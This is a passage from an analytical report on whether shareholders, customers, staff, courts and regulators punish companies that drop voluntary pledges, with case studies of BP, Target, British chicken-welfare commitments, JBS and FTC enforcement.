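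The protest had little effect on BP, which did not bring back the output cut. Herron (2025), in *bp Chairman Lund re-elected to board despite protest vote*, called the protest "largely symbolic" because Lund had announced on 4 April 2025, thirteen days before the vote, that he intended to leave. Under the UK's corporate governance code, when at least 20% of votes go against a board's recommendation, the company should consult shareholders and report back within six months. BP did so in *Response to Resolution 3 Voting Result at 2025 AGM* (2025), saying that investors' views "helped to inform" the choice of the next chair, Albert Manifold.

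Shareholders had more success a year later, when BP needed their permission. In 2015 and 2019, they had passed resolutions giving the company two climate reporting duties. According to Alliance News' *BP shareholders reject management bid to cut climate impact reporting* (2026), BP wanted to end both, arguing that mandatory disclosure rules had "largely superseded" them. Revoking them required 75% of the votes, but BP's *Annual General Meeting (AGM) 2026 poll results* (2026) shows that only 47.47% were in favour. BP must therefore still meet both duties, whereas it had needed no vote to abandon its promise to produce less oil.

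Climate was probably only part of the reason. BP had refused to put forward a resolution from Follow This, a shareholder group that campaigns on oil companies' climate plans, although it had accepted similar ones before. Manifest's *BP's AGM votes* argues that the board's failure to adequately explain this refusal set the context for the whole meeting. Shareholders also defeated a board proposal to allow online-only meetings, which was unrelated to emissions.

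Fewer shareholders opposed the new chair, Manifold, than Lund, by 18.23% to 24.28%. Before the meeting, Follow This' *UK Investor Opposition to BP Climate Shift* (2026) had suggested that materially higher votes against Manifold were possible. BP removed him a month later, but CBS News' *Oil giant BP ousts recently appointed chair over governance concerns* reports that the board cited governance and conduct, so his removal was not a delayed penalty for the climate retreat.

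Some investors have since challenged the new strategy on financial grounds. At the same meeting, just over a quarter of votes backed a resolution asking BP to show that new oil and gas projects would earn an adequate return. The Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility (ACCR), a campaign group, was one of the shareholders behind it. BP published its formal response on 22 October 2026, a day before the six-month deadline, but ACCR complains in *BP results leave shareholders waiting for evidence of upstream spending discipline* that the response still lacked this evidence. ACCR is an interested party, but an investor with no concern for the climate could share its complaint. BP plans to present an updated strategy on 15 December.

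BP's share price shows no sign of a lasting penalty. The shares closed down 0.4% on the day of the 2026 meeting but had risen by nearly 60% over the previous year, according to City AM's *BP suffers shareholder revolt over climate U-turn at crunch AGM*. The war with Iran had pushed up the oil price, so this gain doesn't prove that the retreat paid off, but it would make any financial cost of the retreat hard to detect.

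### Share prices across many companies

An event study can partly correct for other news by averaging the abnormal returns from many announcements. The effects of unrelated news should then roughly cancel out, unless companies regularly announce their pledges alongside other news.

Studies conflict on how investors react to new pledges. Schnabel, Heidari and colleagues, in *The Impact of Voluntary Carbon Goal Announcements on Stock Returns*, studied 188 announcements by American companies between 2018 and 2024 and found an average abnormal return of 0.65% over five days, worth about $490 million to the average company in the sample. Yildirim and Vanwalleghem, in *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance*, found that the founding banks' shares fell by about 2% on average when they joined. Jiang and colleagues found no measurable reaction to targets ending in 2020.

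If the founding banks' shares fell because investors expected the pledge to reduce profits, leaving should have reversed some of the loss. But Yildirim and Vanwalleghem found no significant effect when banks left, or when others joined later. An average effect near zero is compatible with two explanations. Investors may have stopped expecting the pledge to change what a bank lent, in which case abandoning it should move the share price very little. Or the benefit to a bank of escaping political attack and the damage to its reputation may have roughly offset each other.

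### Can large investors hold companies to a pledge?

Shareholders can also penalise a company for retreating by selling its shares, voting or complaining over several years, which an event study would not detect. The largest group organised to do this over climate is Climate Action 100+, a coalition of more than 600 investors that presses the biggest corporate polluters to cut emissions. Its *What GHG Target Regressions in the U.S. Mean for Investors* (2026) reports that a handful of American companies have revised or removed targets, often by omitting them from their latest disclosures without explanation.

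Four investors describe there how they view such companies. Georgia Hall of the fund manager Maple-Brown Abbott raises what may be the most practical consequence, automatic exclusion from funds. Many funds use emissions targets to decide which shares they may hold, and to qualify under European rules on sustainable investment, so a company without a target might be dropped whatever the fund manager thinks of its reasons. The Presbyterian Church's investment arm promises critical review, and the French asset manager Mirova calls a removed target a signal it cannot ignore. But none of the four names a company whose shares it has sold or whose directors it has voted against.

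One reason threats of this kind often achieve little is that an investor who presses a company pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with every other owner. If an investor holds 1% of a company and a campaign would cost it $1 million, the campaign must raise the company's value by more than $100 million before that investor gains. A coalition is supposed to solve this by splitting the work.

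*Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?* (Hastreiter, 2026) tests whether the investor coalition Climate Action 100+ leads companies to act on climate change. It compares how targeted companies changed after the coalition began with how similar large emitters that weren't targeted changed over the same years. The main difficulty is that investors may pick companies that were about to improve anyway. This is less of a concern for the first 100 companies, which the coalition chose mechanically by the size of their emissions. It added another 61, such as Walmart and BMW, at its own discretion.

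The coalition had no statistically significant effect on carbon intensity (emissions per unit of output) or climate disclosure. Medium- and long-term targets became more ambitious, but mainly at the 61 companies that investors had picked by hand, which might have raised their targets anyway. Short-term targets did not change. Companies did not respond more when coalition members owned more of their shares, although members' average combined stake grew from 4% in 2017 to 19.5% in 2023.

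Hastreiter cites more positive earlier work by Chuah and colleagues, who found that targeted companies did reduce their carbon intensity. He objects that they divided emissions by a financial measure, which can move with commodity prices, and left out scope 3. If an oil company sells the same barrels at twice the price, its emissions per dollar of revenue halve even though its emissions stay the same. His criticism seems right for the industries that matter most here. He works for a research centre that supplies data to the coalition, so any bias from his job would more likely have favoured the coalition.

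Hastreiter studied whether investors can get companies to promise and do more, not whether they can stop companies from promising less. Defending an existing target could be easier, since the company has already accepted it. But if members owning a fifth of the shares could not get stronger short-term targets, there is little reason to expect them to protect existing targets that companies find inconvenient.

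### Customers and hypocrisy

Psychologists have a fairly good idea why people dislike hypocrites. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jordan, Sommers and colleagues proposed that someone who condemns bad behaviour also signals that they don't do it themselves, and that a hypocrite's signal is false. Across five experiments, participants took condemnation as stronger evidence of good conduct than a direct claim to behave well, and they judged a hypocrite more harshly than someone who simply lied about their own conduct. They did not think badly of people who condemned something while admitting that they did it too, but confessing to an unrelated failing didn't help.

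The experiments were about individuals, but the theory applies naturally to pledges. A company that announces a target gains a reputation as one that will meet it. If it then drops the target silently, it keeps a reputation it no longer deserves. By admitting the change, it stops giving that false impression, so on this theory customers who learn of the change should be less angry.

In *Corporate Hypocrisy* (2009), Wagner, Lutz and Weitz had participants read a company's statement about its social responsibility and a report of conduct that contradicted it. Participants thought the company more hypocritical when the statement came before the conduct than when it came after. A retreat from a pledge follows this more damaging order. In a later experiment, preparing the audience for possible criticism made the company seem less hypocritical. This may help explain why companies like conditional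 pledges, which warn people that the company could fall short.

In these experiments, the researcher shows every participant the contradiction. Outside the laboratory, most customers never hear of it, and those who hear of it must then find another shop. The experiments are therefore good evidence that customers can be angry about a retreat, but they don't show how much money a company will lose.

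In January 2025 Target, the American retailer, said it was ending its three-year diversity goals, and church leaders and activists called for a boycott. In the quarter from February to April, its comparable sales, which leave out the effect of opening and closing stores, fell by 3.8% from a year earlier. Brian Cornell, then its chief executive, said the causes included the reaction to the January announcement, weak consumer confidence and uncertainty about tariffs, but that Target could not reliably estimate the effect of each.

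Companies rarely admit that a retreat reduced their sales. But Walmart had also cut back its diversity programmes, in November 2024, and its comparable American sales rose by 4.5% over almost the same months. So a retreat does not by itself drive shoppers away. Two explanations fit the sales figures. Walmart sells far more groceries than Target, and people keep buying groceries when they are worried about money, which could account for much of the gap. Target had also promoted its support for diversity more than Walmart had, so its customers may have felt more deceived, as the false-signalling theory would predict.

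Target's share price is weaker evidence than its sales. World Finance's *2026* reports that the shares have lost more than half their value since their 2020 highs, but Target still had its diversity goals for over four years of that period. The same article mentions a newer boycott over Target's dealings with ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, which makes it even harder to attribute later losses to the diversity decision.

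### Eggs and chickens

Animal welfare groups have spent years winning pledges from food companies and then checking whether the companies keep them. Their results with eggs and with chicken meat in Britain differ greatly.

When The Humane League UK, a campaign group, began work in 2017, 52% of the UK's laying hens were in cage-free systems. About 83% of UK egg production is now cage-free, according to *THL UK's reflections on the Sustainable Chicken Forum*. The group counts a campaign against Noble Foods, the country's largest egg producer, as its biggest success and says it spared 4.3 million hens from cages. These are a campaigner's figures, and pledges don't explain all of the change, since others had been campaigning against cages since the 1960s.

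Campaigners also wanted better lives for chickens raised for meat. The Better Chicken Commitment, created in 2017, asks companies to use slower-growing breeds and to keep no more than 30 kilograms of bird per square metre, compared with the usual British limit of 39 (*KFC, Nando's, Wagamama and Burger King drop pledge*). Companies in Britain had generally promised to comply by 2026. In February 2026, eight businesses that own or franchise 18 restaurant brands left together. They included Burger King, Nando's, KFC, The Restaurant Group and The Big Table (Ryan, 2026, *18 major hospitality brands step back from Better Chicken Commitment*). They set up their own Sustainable Chicken Forum, which leaves out the move to slower-growing breeds (Nation.Cymru, *Animal welfare row erupts as major food firms exit science-backed chicken pledge*).

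The businesses said that they no longer thought the commitment was the right framework for the next stage of welfare improvements. Burrows, in *Losing hope for happier chickens as 'big 8' walk out of agreement*, quotes a statement from their trade body, UKHospitality, that refers to a "shared supply challenge". Supply is probably a real obstacle. A shed that holds 30 kilograms per square metre instead of 39 needs 30% more floor space to produce the same weight of chicken, even before counting the extra days that a slower-growing bird takes to reach its weight. Restaurant chains can't buy these birds until farmers raise them, and farmers won't raise them without buyers. But eight large buyers acting together are well placed to solve that problem by promising to buy the birds, and these eight acted together to leave the commitment instead.

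Leaving as a group also made each company harder to punish. Suppose campaigners can afford only one big campaign at a time, and it would cost the targeted restaurant chain £8 million. A chain that leaves alone can expect to lose £8 million. If eight leave together and campaigners are equally likely to target any of them, each has an expected loss of £1 million. The joint exit attracted more attention than a single one would have, which made a campaign more likely, but each chain's expected loss could still fall.

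It also left customers with fewer alternatives. Someone annoyed with KFC could find that Nando's and Burger King had dropped the same promise. Egg buyers can switch more easily, because British law requires boxes to state how the hens were kept, and free-range eggs are usually on the same shelf. Campaigners can also follow progress more easily, using public trackers such as Compassion in World Farming's EggTrack, which shows how far individual companies have got with their cage-free pledges.

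The animal charity RSPCA responded to the exit with an open letter asking the 18 chains to recommit, as Nub News' *Crewe diners consume lower welfare chicken as restaurant chains drop commitment* reports. Bad publicity may harm a company, but it is not a measured loss of sales. The wider programme also survived the exit. *THL UK's reflections on the Sustainable Chicken Forum* reports 110 remaining commitments that affect Britain. However, a company may not yet have had to pay for a commitment that remains, and donors have reason to care whether it has. *KFC, Nando's, Wagamama and Burger King drop pledge* raises the question of what such exits imply for estimates of how much good these charities do per pound. If a pledge would help a million birds when kept, but there is a 40% chance that the company will drop it before changing anything, the expected benefit is 600,000 birds.

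### Staff

Employees learn of a retreat sooner than customers and can be expensive to replace, which in theory gives them considerable power. Amazon's staff have tried to use that power to win a climate pledge and later to defend one. In September 2019, the day before employees planned to walk out over its climate record, the company announced a goal of net zero by 2040. In May 2023 it dropped Shipment Zero, a goal of making half its shipments net zero by 2030, saying the companywide goal made it unnecessary. Staff walked out at the end of that month over climate policy and an order to return to the office, but Amazon did not restore the goal.

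The timing in 2019 suggests that staff influenced at least when Amazon made its pledge, though Amazon must have been preparing the plan for some time. Staff found it harder to defend a pledge than to win one. Announcing a goal for 2040 costs a company little at first, while restoring one for 2030 means spending money soon and admitting a mistake. Amazon had also been laying off thousands of office workers by 2023, so it had less reason to fear that staff would quit. Two episodes at one company don't show how much power staff have in general, but there are few clear cases of employees reversing a retreat.

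### When a cost appears

Opponents need a specific pledge to hold a company to. BP's pledge to produce 40% less oil and gas by 2030 was precise enough that anyone could see the company had abandoned it, which is partly why the retreat became a public dispute. When companies make vaguer pledges or quietly drop them, opponents can't challenge the change unless someone has kept a record of each company's pledges.

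BP's investors and Britain's chicken campaigners both found that catching a company going back on a pledge is not enough to punish it. Customers need a substitute they can easily buy, and when companies abandon a pledge together, some of those substitutes disappear. Somebody also has to organise the protesters, because a single shopper or small shareholder bears the burden of protesting and gets almost none of the benefit. Target's opponents had a specific decision to protest against and plenty of rival shops to use instead. Theirs is the only one of these cases in which the company itself linked a retreat to lost sales.

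Organised opponents of a pledge can also push a company to retreat from it. Elliott, a single fund with a stake in BP, wanted higher returns and could threaten the managers' jobs, while shareholders who objected to the retreat could mostly only cast protest votes. They stopped BP only over the two reporting duties, where its rules gave a minority of just over 25% a veto.

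## Can courts and regulators punish a company for a pledge it has dropped?

A regulator can bring a case on behalf of many people who each have too little at stake to act alone, which removes one obstacle that protected BP and the British restaurant chains. But consumer and securities laws mostly punish misleading statements, so a company that openly drops a goal usually doesn't violate them. It may violate both kinds of law if it abandons the goal but leaves the old promise on its website.

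Suppose a manufacturer promised in 2022 to halve its emissions by 2030. If its managers meant to do it and had reason to think they could, the promise accurately described their plans. If they announce in 2026 that they have dropped the goal, that is accurate too. But if they drop it privately and keep printing it on the packaging, new customers read a false claim. If they never had a plan, the promise was misleading from the start, and withdrawing it later doesn't change that.

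### What makes a practice deceptive

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the agency's policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), a deceptive statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. It must also be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC does not have to show that the practice actually misled anyone.

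Whether a dropped pledge is likely to mislead depends mainly on what the company still tells the public. An old promise on a live web page implies that the company still has the goal. Deleting the page ends that implication, and the company usually has no duty to announce the deletion. Under the 1983 policy, omitting information is deceptive if the company's other statements would mislead people without it, but not merely because consumers would benefit from knowing it. Under a rule like this, a regulator would struggle to prosecute most of the 320 companies that let their 2020 emissions targets lapse, unless they kept advertising those targets.

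The policy does not address corporate goals, but its treatment of opinions suggests how to judge such goals. An opinion can be deceptive if the speaker does not honestly hold it or misrepresents the basis for it. By the same reasoning, a company that announces a target implies that it intends to meet the target and has some reason to think it can.

The FTC generally ignores obvious exaggeration because reasonable consumers don't take it seriously, although it rejected that defence from a seller that called its television antenna an "electronic miracle". "Committed to a better planet" is probably harmless exaggeration, but "net zero by 2040" is harder to defend that way because it gives a date and a measurable result. The FTC also warns that fine print may not correct a misleading headline, so a company that advertises a target to shoppers can't rely on a note deep in a report to tell them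 the target has changed.

Materiality is easiest to show when the company advertised the pledge. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, because a business is unlikely to pay to promote something it thinks customers ignore. In harder cases, the FTC may need a consumer survey or evidence that the product costs more than a similar one without the claimed feature. A target that appears only in a sustainability report is harder to connect to customers' buying decisions.

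The FTC is also less inclined to bring deception cases over cheap products that people buy often and can easily evaluate, because a seller that disappoints its customers will lose them. A company with a climate pledge can't rely on this reasoning, because customers can't judge the emissions from producing a burger the way they can judge its taste.

Securities law protects investors in a similar way, but a 1995 American law shields many company forecasts and plans from private lawsuits if the company labels them as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings. Investors who sue for fraud must also generally show that the deception caused them a loss, often by pointing to a fall in the share price when the truth came out. Jiang and colleagues found no significant fall in share prices when companies missed their 2020 targets, so most of those companies' shareholders would have had little to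 claim.

### Changing a promise after customers have relied on it

In 2004 the FTC brought its first case over a material change to a privacy policy, against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading products. The company's website promised not to sell, rent or loan customers' personal information without their explicit consent, never to give outsiders information about children under 13, and to notify customers of material changes to the policy.

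In its complaint, *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004), the FTC alleged that in April 2003 the company began renting out customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and purchase histories, along with the age ranges and gender of their children. Gateway did not rewrite its policy to allow this until 20 June. It did nothing else to alert customers, and it continued until 1 July to rent out information it had collected under the old policy.

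Two of the FTC's charges were for deception. Gateway had shared the information while promising not to, and it had broken a separate promise to notify customers. The third charge was that applying the new policy to old information was *unfair*. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Parents who had already handed over their details could not take them back. Howard Beales, the FTC's head of consumer protection, said, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played." The unfairness charge matters most for dropped pledges because it does not require a false statement.

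Under the settlement, Gateway could share a customer's old information only if that customer expressly agreed. A prominent notice would not have been enough. Gateway could still offer future customers different terms if it described them honestly.

Gateway also had to give up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals, which is a weak deterrent. If a company only has to hand back its gains, the loss L in the earlier model equals the saving S, and breaking the promise pays unless the company is certain to be caught. With a 10% chance of being caught, Gateway would have expected to lose about $461 for a gain of $4,608. Legal fees and bad publicity add to the loss, and a company that breaks a final FTC order also faces civil penalties, which in 2008 ran to $11,000 per violation.

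FTC staff applied the Gateway reasoning to AI in a February post on the FTC's *Technology Blog* (2024). AI companies want more data and may already hold plenty of it under old privacy promises. The staff warned that it may be unfair or deceptive to loosen those promises and tell customers only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to the terms. They cited Gateway and a 2023 case against a genetic testing company that had widened its data sharing in the same way.

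The post was still on the FTC website in 2026 with no notice of withdrawal, although Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI* reports that the agency had removed at least three other AI posts from the same period. A staff post has no legal force of its own, so whether the FTC would still bring such a case matters more than whether the post is still up.

The FTC would probably act if the company had hidden the change. In *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, DiResta (2026) reports that the agency has narrowed its approach to AI but still pursues deception. In December 2025 it set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, because the service was not unlawful just because customers might use it to write fake reviews. But in July 2026 it proposed a policy on AI accuracy under which companies cannot hide important disclosures in their terms of service.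 The outlook for a case based only on unfairness is less clear, since the recent AI cases DiResta describes are about false claims.

### The thousand-dollar promise

In 2008 the FTC went further and took action over a promise that a company had abandoned fairly openly. In 1994 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which sets technical standards, was choosing a way for old and new Ethernet devices to agree on a speed. National Semiconductor offered its NWay technology and promised in a letter that, if the IEEE adopted it, any company could license it for a single payment of $1,000. According to the FTC's analysis in the Federal Register (2008), the IEEE considered rival technologies, and leaving the feature out, before it chose NWay.

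In 1998 National transferred the patents to a start-up, Vertical Networks, and gave it a copy of the letter. Four years later Vertical wrote to the IEEE saying that new terms replaced the old offer, and then signed licences for far more than $1,000. The patents then passed to Negotiated Data Solutions, or N-Data, a company owned by the lawyer who had handled Vertical's patents. N-Data, which also knew about the letter, refused requests for the $1,000 licence and threatened to sue companies that would not pay more. By then the standard dominated the market, and manufacturers could not practically switch to another technology.

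Nobody alleged that National had lied in 1994, and Vertical had told the IEEE about the new terms, so a deception case would have been difficult. The FTC instead charged N-Data with an unfair practice and an unfair method of competition. It argued that the industry had invested heavily, relying on the promise, and that N-Data was exploiting those investments. Its main precedent was the Orkin case, in which a pest control company had raised fees for more than 200,000 customers after promising them in writing never to do so.

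The FTC limited its theory, writing that "merely breaching a prior commitment is not enough" and that the case depended on the setting. If the promise had not influenced the choice of standard, or if manufacturers had been able to protect themselves, N-Data would probably have done nothing unfair. In the settlement, N-Data agreed to offer the $1,000 licence before enforcing the patents. If a company ignored the offer for 120 days, N-Data could sue, but it then had to make a second offer at $35,000.

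The FTC (2008) announced that the commissioners had approved the complaint and settlement by three votes to two. Majoras (2008) disputed much of the majority's account in *Dissenting Statement of Chairman Majoras*. She wrote that other patent holders had changed their promises to the IEEE during those years, and that the IEEE had posted Vertical's new terms without objecting. She added that no company had tried to accept the $1,000 offer until after the new terms were posted, and only one had paid materially more. She also objected to using consumer protection law on behalf of large computer manufacturers, any of which could have signed a binding licence in the 1990s. Businesses often try to get out of price commitments, and she thought the majority had given no principle for deciding when this becomes unfair competition.

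In the FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2008), the majority rejected her version of the facts and denied that all the affected companies were large and sophisticated. Kovacic (2008), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner William E. Kovacic*, warned that the theory could spread further than the majority expected, because state courts often follow the FTC when they interpret their own consumer laws, and some states let private parties sue for triple damages. He also pointed out that N-Data had said it would not fight the case, which can tempt an agency to relax its standards. The Commission approved the final order by three votes to one, and Kovacic, by then the chairman, voted against it (FTC (2008)).

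A signed licence would have been safer, as Majoras said, but a public promise to a standards body is meant to let hundreds of companies rely on it without each negotiating a contract. The majority had good reason to protect that. Kovacic's last objection is harder to answer. Because N-Data settled, no court ruled on whether the FTC's theory was sound, so the case is a weak precedent for punishing companies that openly drop a pledge.

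Few voluntary pledges create this much dependence. Someone who chose a brand of beef because of its climate target can switch brands next week. A closer parallel is a farmer who built larger sheds because restaurant chains had promised to buy chickens raised to a higher standard. Even the FTC's theory might not help that farmer, because a farmer is a supplier, not a consumer. A purchase agreement would protect the farmer much better.

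### JBS and its net-zero "goal"

New York's case against JBS, the world's largest meat company, tested whether a climate target could itself be a misleading claim. In 2021 JBS set a target of net zero by 2040. *Exclusive-Brazilian meatpacker JBS says net-zero emissions pledge was 'never a promise'* (Eschenbacher, Magalhaes and Jessop, 2025) reports that the company used the words "commitment" and "pledge" and the slogan "anything less is not an option".

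New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued JBS's American subsidiary in February 2024, while JBS still had its net-zero target. She alleged that the company had no viable plan to meet the target, had not calculated its total emissions and was planning to produce more meat. According to Kelley Drye's *JBS Settles NY AG Greenwashing Suit for $1.1 Million*, a court dismissed the case in January 2025 but let the state file an amended complaint. The court pointed to steps JBS had taken, including a $1 billion bond linked to its climate goals. It also reasoned that words such as "ambition" and "goal" do not amount to a specific promise. This seems generous to JBS, which had also used much firmer words.

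JBS settled New York's climate suit in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing (Insurance Journal's *Meatpacker JBS to Pay $1.1 Million to Settle New York Climate Suit*, 2025). It agreed to pay $1.1 million towards a Cornell University programme on climate-friendly farming and to call net zero a "goal" in consumer-facing statements, instead of a "pledge" or "commitment". It also had to name the specific steps behind any claim that it was taking action, and to review its public statements annually for three years. It did not have to correct its old sustainability reports.

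The payment was small for a company of this size. It equals 0.11% of the $1 billion bond, so one year's interest savings would have covered it if the climate goals had lowered the interest rate by 0.11 percentage points.

Eight months later, on 8 July 2026, JBS dropped the goal altogether. It now plans to cut its scope 1 and 2 emissions by 30% by 2030 and 70% by 2050, from 2019 levels (ESG Dive). Those emissions make up barely 3% of its carbon footprint, according to Supply Chain Dive, so meeting the 2050 target would reduce the total by about 2%. JBS no longer has a target for scope 3 emissions, which include methane from cattle.

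JBS's sustainability chief, Jason Weller, published a statement on the same day explaining this change, although he called it "sharpening its climate goals". Mongabay's *Meat giant JBS silently ditches bolder environmental targets in latest review* (2026) is therefore only partly fair in treating it as a quiet retreat. But according to SEJ's *World's Largest Meat Company Abandons Climate and Deforestation Goals* (2026), JBS's report left out its earlier goal of ending deforestation in its Brazilian supply chains without explanation.

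The settlement did nothing to prevent the withdrawal, because it only governed how JBS described its target. It may even have made withdrawing easier. JBS had spent the previous months calling net zero a goal, as the state required, and Weller could now describe the 2021 announcement as an "ambition" (Leatherbiz's *JBS reworks its climate goals to focus on its own operations*, 2026). The lawsuit had also made the target more expensive to keep. But JBS blamed the practical difficulty of reaching net zero, and outsiders cannot tell how much the legal pressure contributed.

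Dropping a target does not cancel liability for earlier claims about it. A week before the New York settlement, the environmental group Mighty Earth separately sued JBS in Washington, D.C., over statements that the company would be net zero by 2040 (Mighty Earth). A court could still find those statements misleading. Earthjustice, another environmental group, argues that JBS had plenty of warning, because it kept making claims after the advertising industry's own watchdog had found them unsubstantiated.

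Kelley Drye, a law firm, tells its clients that "goals" may carry less legal risk than "pledges" or "commitments". Conditions like those in Constellation Energy's carbon-free target also reduce that risk, because a customer could hardly claim that the company had guaranteed the result. Softer wording gives the public a truer picture of an uncertain plan, but it also makes it harder to say later that a company broke its word.

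### The Dutch case against Shell

A lawsuit that does not depend on a pledge can avoid these arguments about wording. In May 2021 a court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its net emissions, including those of its customers, by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. The environmental group Milieudefensie had brought the case under the general duty of care in Dutch law, which requires companies to avoid causing unlawful harm to others. The judges used human rights and climate science to decide what that duty meant for Shell.

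Shell could not have escaped the order by deleting its climate targets, and a rival that had never set any could have faced the same claim. This approach therefore gives companies no reason to avoid setting targets. But it left the judges to decide how much Shell should cut. In November 2024 the appeal court overturned the order. It agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions but found too little scientific agreement on the percentage that an individual company should cut. It also doubted that limiting Shell's sales of oil and gas would reduce emissions, since other companies could supply the same customers. Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court.

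The appeal judges could not simply have held Shell to its own target. By then Shell had weakened its 2030 target and dropped its 2035 one, and neither had ever been legally binding. A statute could have set a target and required Shell to meet it.

### When companies stop making claims

In June 2024 Canada's Parliament amended the Competition Act to make environmental claims easier to challenge. As passed, the law required companies to support claims about the environmental benefits of their business with adequate evidence, using an internationally recognised method. Penalties could reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue. The Pathways Alliance, a group of the largest oil sands producers, had been promoting a plan for net-zero emissions from its members' operations by 2050. It removed almost everything from its website and blamed uncertainty about the new law.

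Critics of such laws argue that large penalties silence honest companies as well as dishonest ones, particularly where a company can be liable without intending to mislead. Suppose an environmental claim would bring a company $2 million in extra business, and the penalty for inadequate evidence is $300 million. Even if the company is 99% sure its evidence would satisfy a court, its expected penalty is $3 million, so it does better to say nothing. Customers then can't distinguish it from a company that has done nothing for the environment.

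A smaller penalty could avoid this. At $20 million, the careful company's expected penalty is only $200,000, so it makes the claim. A company with a 50% chance of losing in court faces an expected $10 million and stays quiet. But these figures assume that every claim is challenged. If only one in ten goes to court, the doubtful company's expected penalty falls to $1 million and it makes the claim too. At that rate of enforcement, the $300 million penalty works better, since it costs the careful company an expected $300,000 and the doubtful one $15 million. The right penalty therefore depends on how often regulators and campaigners bring cases, which nobody can know when a law is new. That uncertainty may explain some of the silence in Canada.

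Defenders of strict laws reply that silence is better than a false promise. They are right when a company has no viable plan behind its claim, as New York alleged, because customers who hear nothing at least don't pay extra because of a false promise. The argument is less convincing when the company has a real plan, because once it takes the plan offline, outsiders can no longer check its progress or notice if it gives up.

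Under a European Union directive adopted in 2024, a company that advertises its future environmental performance to consumers must have a detailed and realistic public plan with measurable targets and deadlines. An independent expert must regularly check its progress, and consumers must be able to see the findings. A company with a serious plan can meet these conditions at some expense. If it later abandons the plan, it will find it hard to keep advertising the goal. But the rules apply to what companies tell consumers, so a company that finds them too demanding can take the target off its packaging and leave it in a report for investors, where few customers will see it change.

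## Does behaviour change when a pledge is dropped?

Consumer and securities laws mostly govern what a company says about its pledge. The harm from dropping a pledge depends on whether it was changing what the company did. If a bank would have made the same loans without its climate pledge, dropping the pledge won't send any more money to oil companies.

Some effects are fairly easy to observe. After American distillers ended their voluntary ban on broadcast advertising in 1996, viewers could see whether spirits adverts appeared, and satellite images have let researchers estimate how much forest the Amazon soy agreement saved. Corporate emissions and bank loans are harder to judge because nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what a company would have done if it had never made the pledge.

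The Japan Times (2024) reported that European members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance had cut lending to the sectors they targeted, such as oil and gas, by 20% since 2018, but that banks with no such commitment had cut theirs by the same amount. Anyone who looked only at the members would have credited the pledge with a fall that also happened at banks without one.

### Comparing companies with and without a pledge

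Comparing a company before and after its pledge is misleading because carbon prices, new laws and cheaper solar panels affect companies whether or not they pledge. Comparing companies that pledge with those that don't is also misleading because the two groups differ from the start. For example, a well-run company with falling emissions has more reason to promise further cuts.

The difference-in-differences method combines the two comparisons. Suppose a steelmaker's emissions fall by 10% in the three years after its pledge, while a similar steelmaker with no pledge cuts its emissions by 6% over the same period. The method attributes only the difference, 4 percentage points, to the pledge. The two companies' emissions can start at different levels, but the method assumes they would have followed parallel trends without the pledge.

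Researchers can't prove this assumption, but they can check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the pledge. Even if they did, the method can give the wrong answer. If the first steelmaker pledged because it had just ordered a cleaner furnace, its emissions would have fallen faster anyway, and researchers would wrongly attribute the difference to the pledge.

### Net-zero targets and emissions

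In *Corporate net zero targets*, Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) applied this method to large companies, mostly in high-emitting industries. Of the 1,972 companies with data on targets, 70 had a long-term net-zero target in 2019 and 1,236 had one by 2024. Because companies adopted their targets in different years, the researchers could compare each year's adopters with companies that had not yet adopted one.

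The adopters managed climate issues better than the other companies even before adopting. On a score that gives more weight to rarer practices, they averaged 1.84, against 1.21 for the others. The researchers therefore matched adopters with companies of similar market value, emissions, management score, region and industry. This left 906 companies, with averages of 1.75 for the adopters and 1.73 for the others.

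The adopters' emissions tended to fall relative to those of the matched companies in the two to three years after adoption, but every confidence interval included zero, so the data fit either a modest effect or none. The figures, from the commercial data provider Trucost, leave out emissions from the use of a company's products, which is a serious gap for oil companies and carmakers because their customers burn the fuel.

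A second dataset filled that gap for about 200 companies by measuring emissions per unit of physical output, such as a tonne of steel. It showed a larger fall, which was statistically significant for companies that adopted targets in 2021 and 2022. But the sample was too small to match companies that had targets with similar ones that didn't, so the fall may reflect the kind of company that sets targets rather than the effect of the targets.

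Dietz and Hastreiter also looked at 13 management practices, since a company can reorganise faster than it can rebuild a factory. Adopters made more progress than matched companies on the demanding practices, such as planning for different climate scenarios or setting an internal carbon price. Some of that progress came in the year before the announcement, mainly among companies that adopted in 2021. These companies may have been preparing for the pledge, in which case it had an effect before they announced it. Or they may have been changing anyway and used the pledge to publicise the changes.

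On a broader scale that includes basic practices, adopters' scores fell relative to those of the matched companies, significantly so by the third year. This was because companies without targets were catching up on basics such as publishing a climate policy or making a board member responsible for it, not because adopters had got worse.

A company that drops a 2050 target after a few years is therefore unlikely to start emitting much more straight away, but it might have made big cuts later had it kept the target. Dietz and Hastreiter point out that a company may reasonably wait for cheaper technology or clearer government policy, but that waiting is worse for the climate even if the company reaches zero on time. A company that emits 100 tonnes a year in 2025 and cuts steadily to zero by 2050 emits 1,250 tonnes in total. If it does nothing until 2040 and then cuts steadily to zero by 2050,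 it emits 2,000 tonnes. It meets the 2050 target either way, so dropping a 2030 target can increase total emissions even if the company keeps its 2050 target.

### The rise and fall of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

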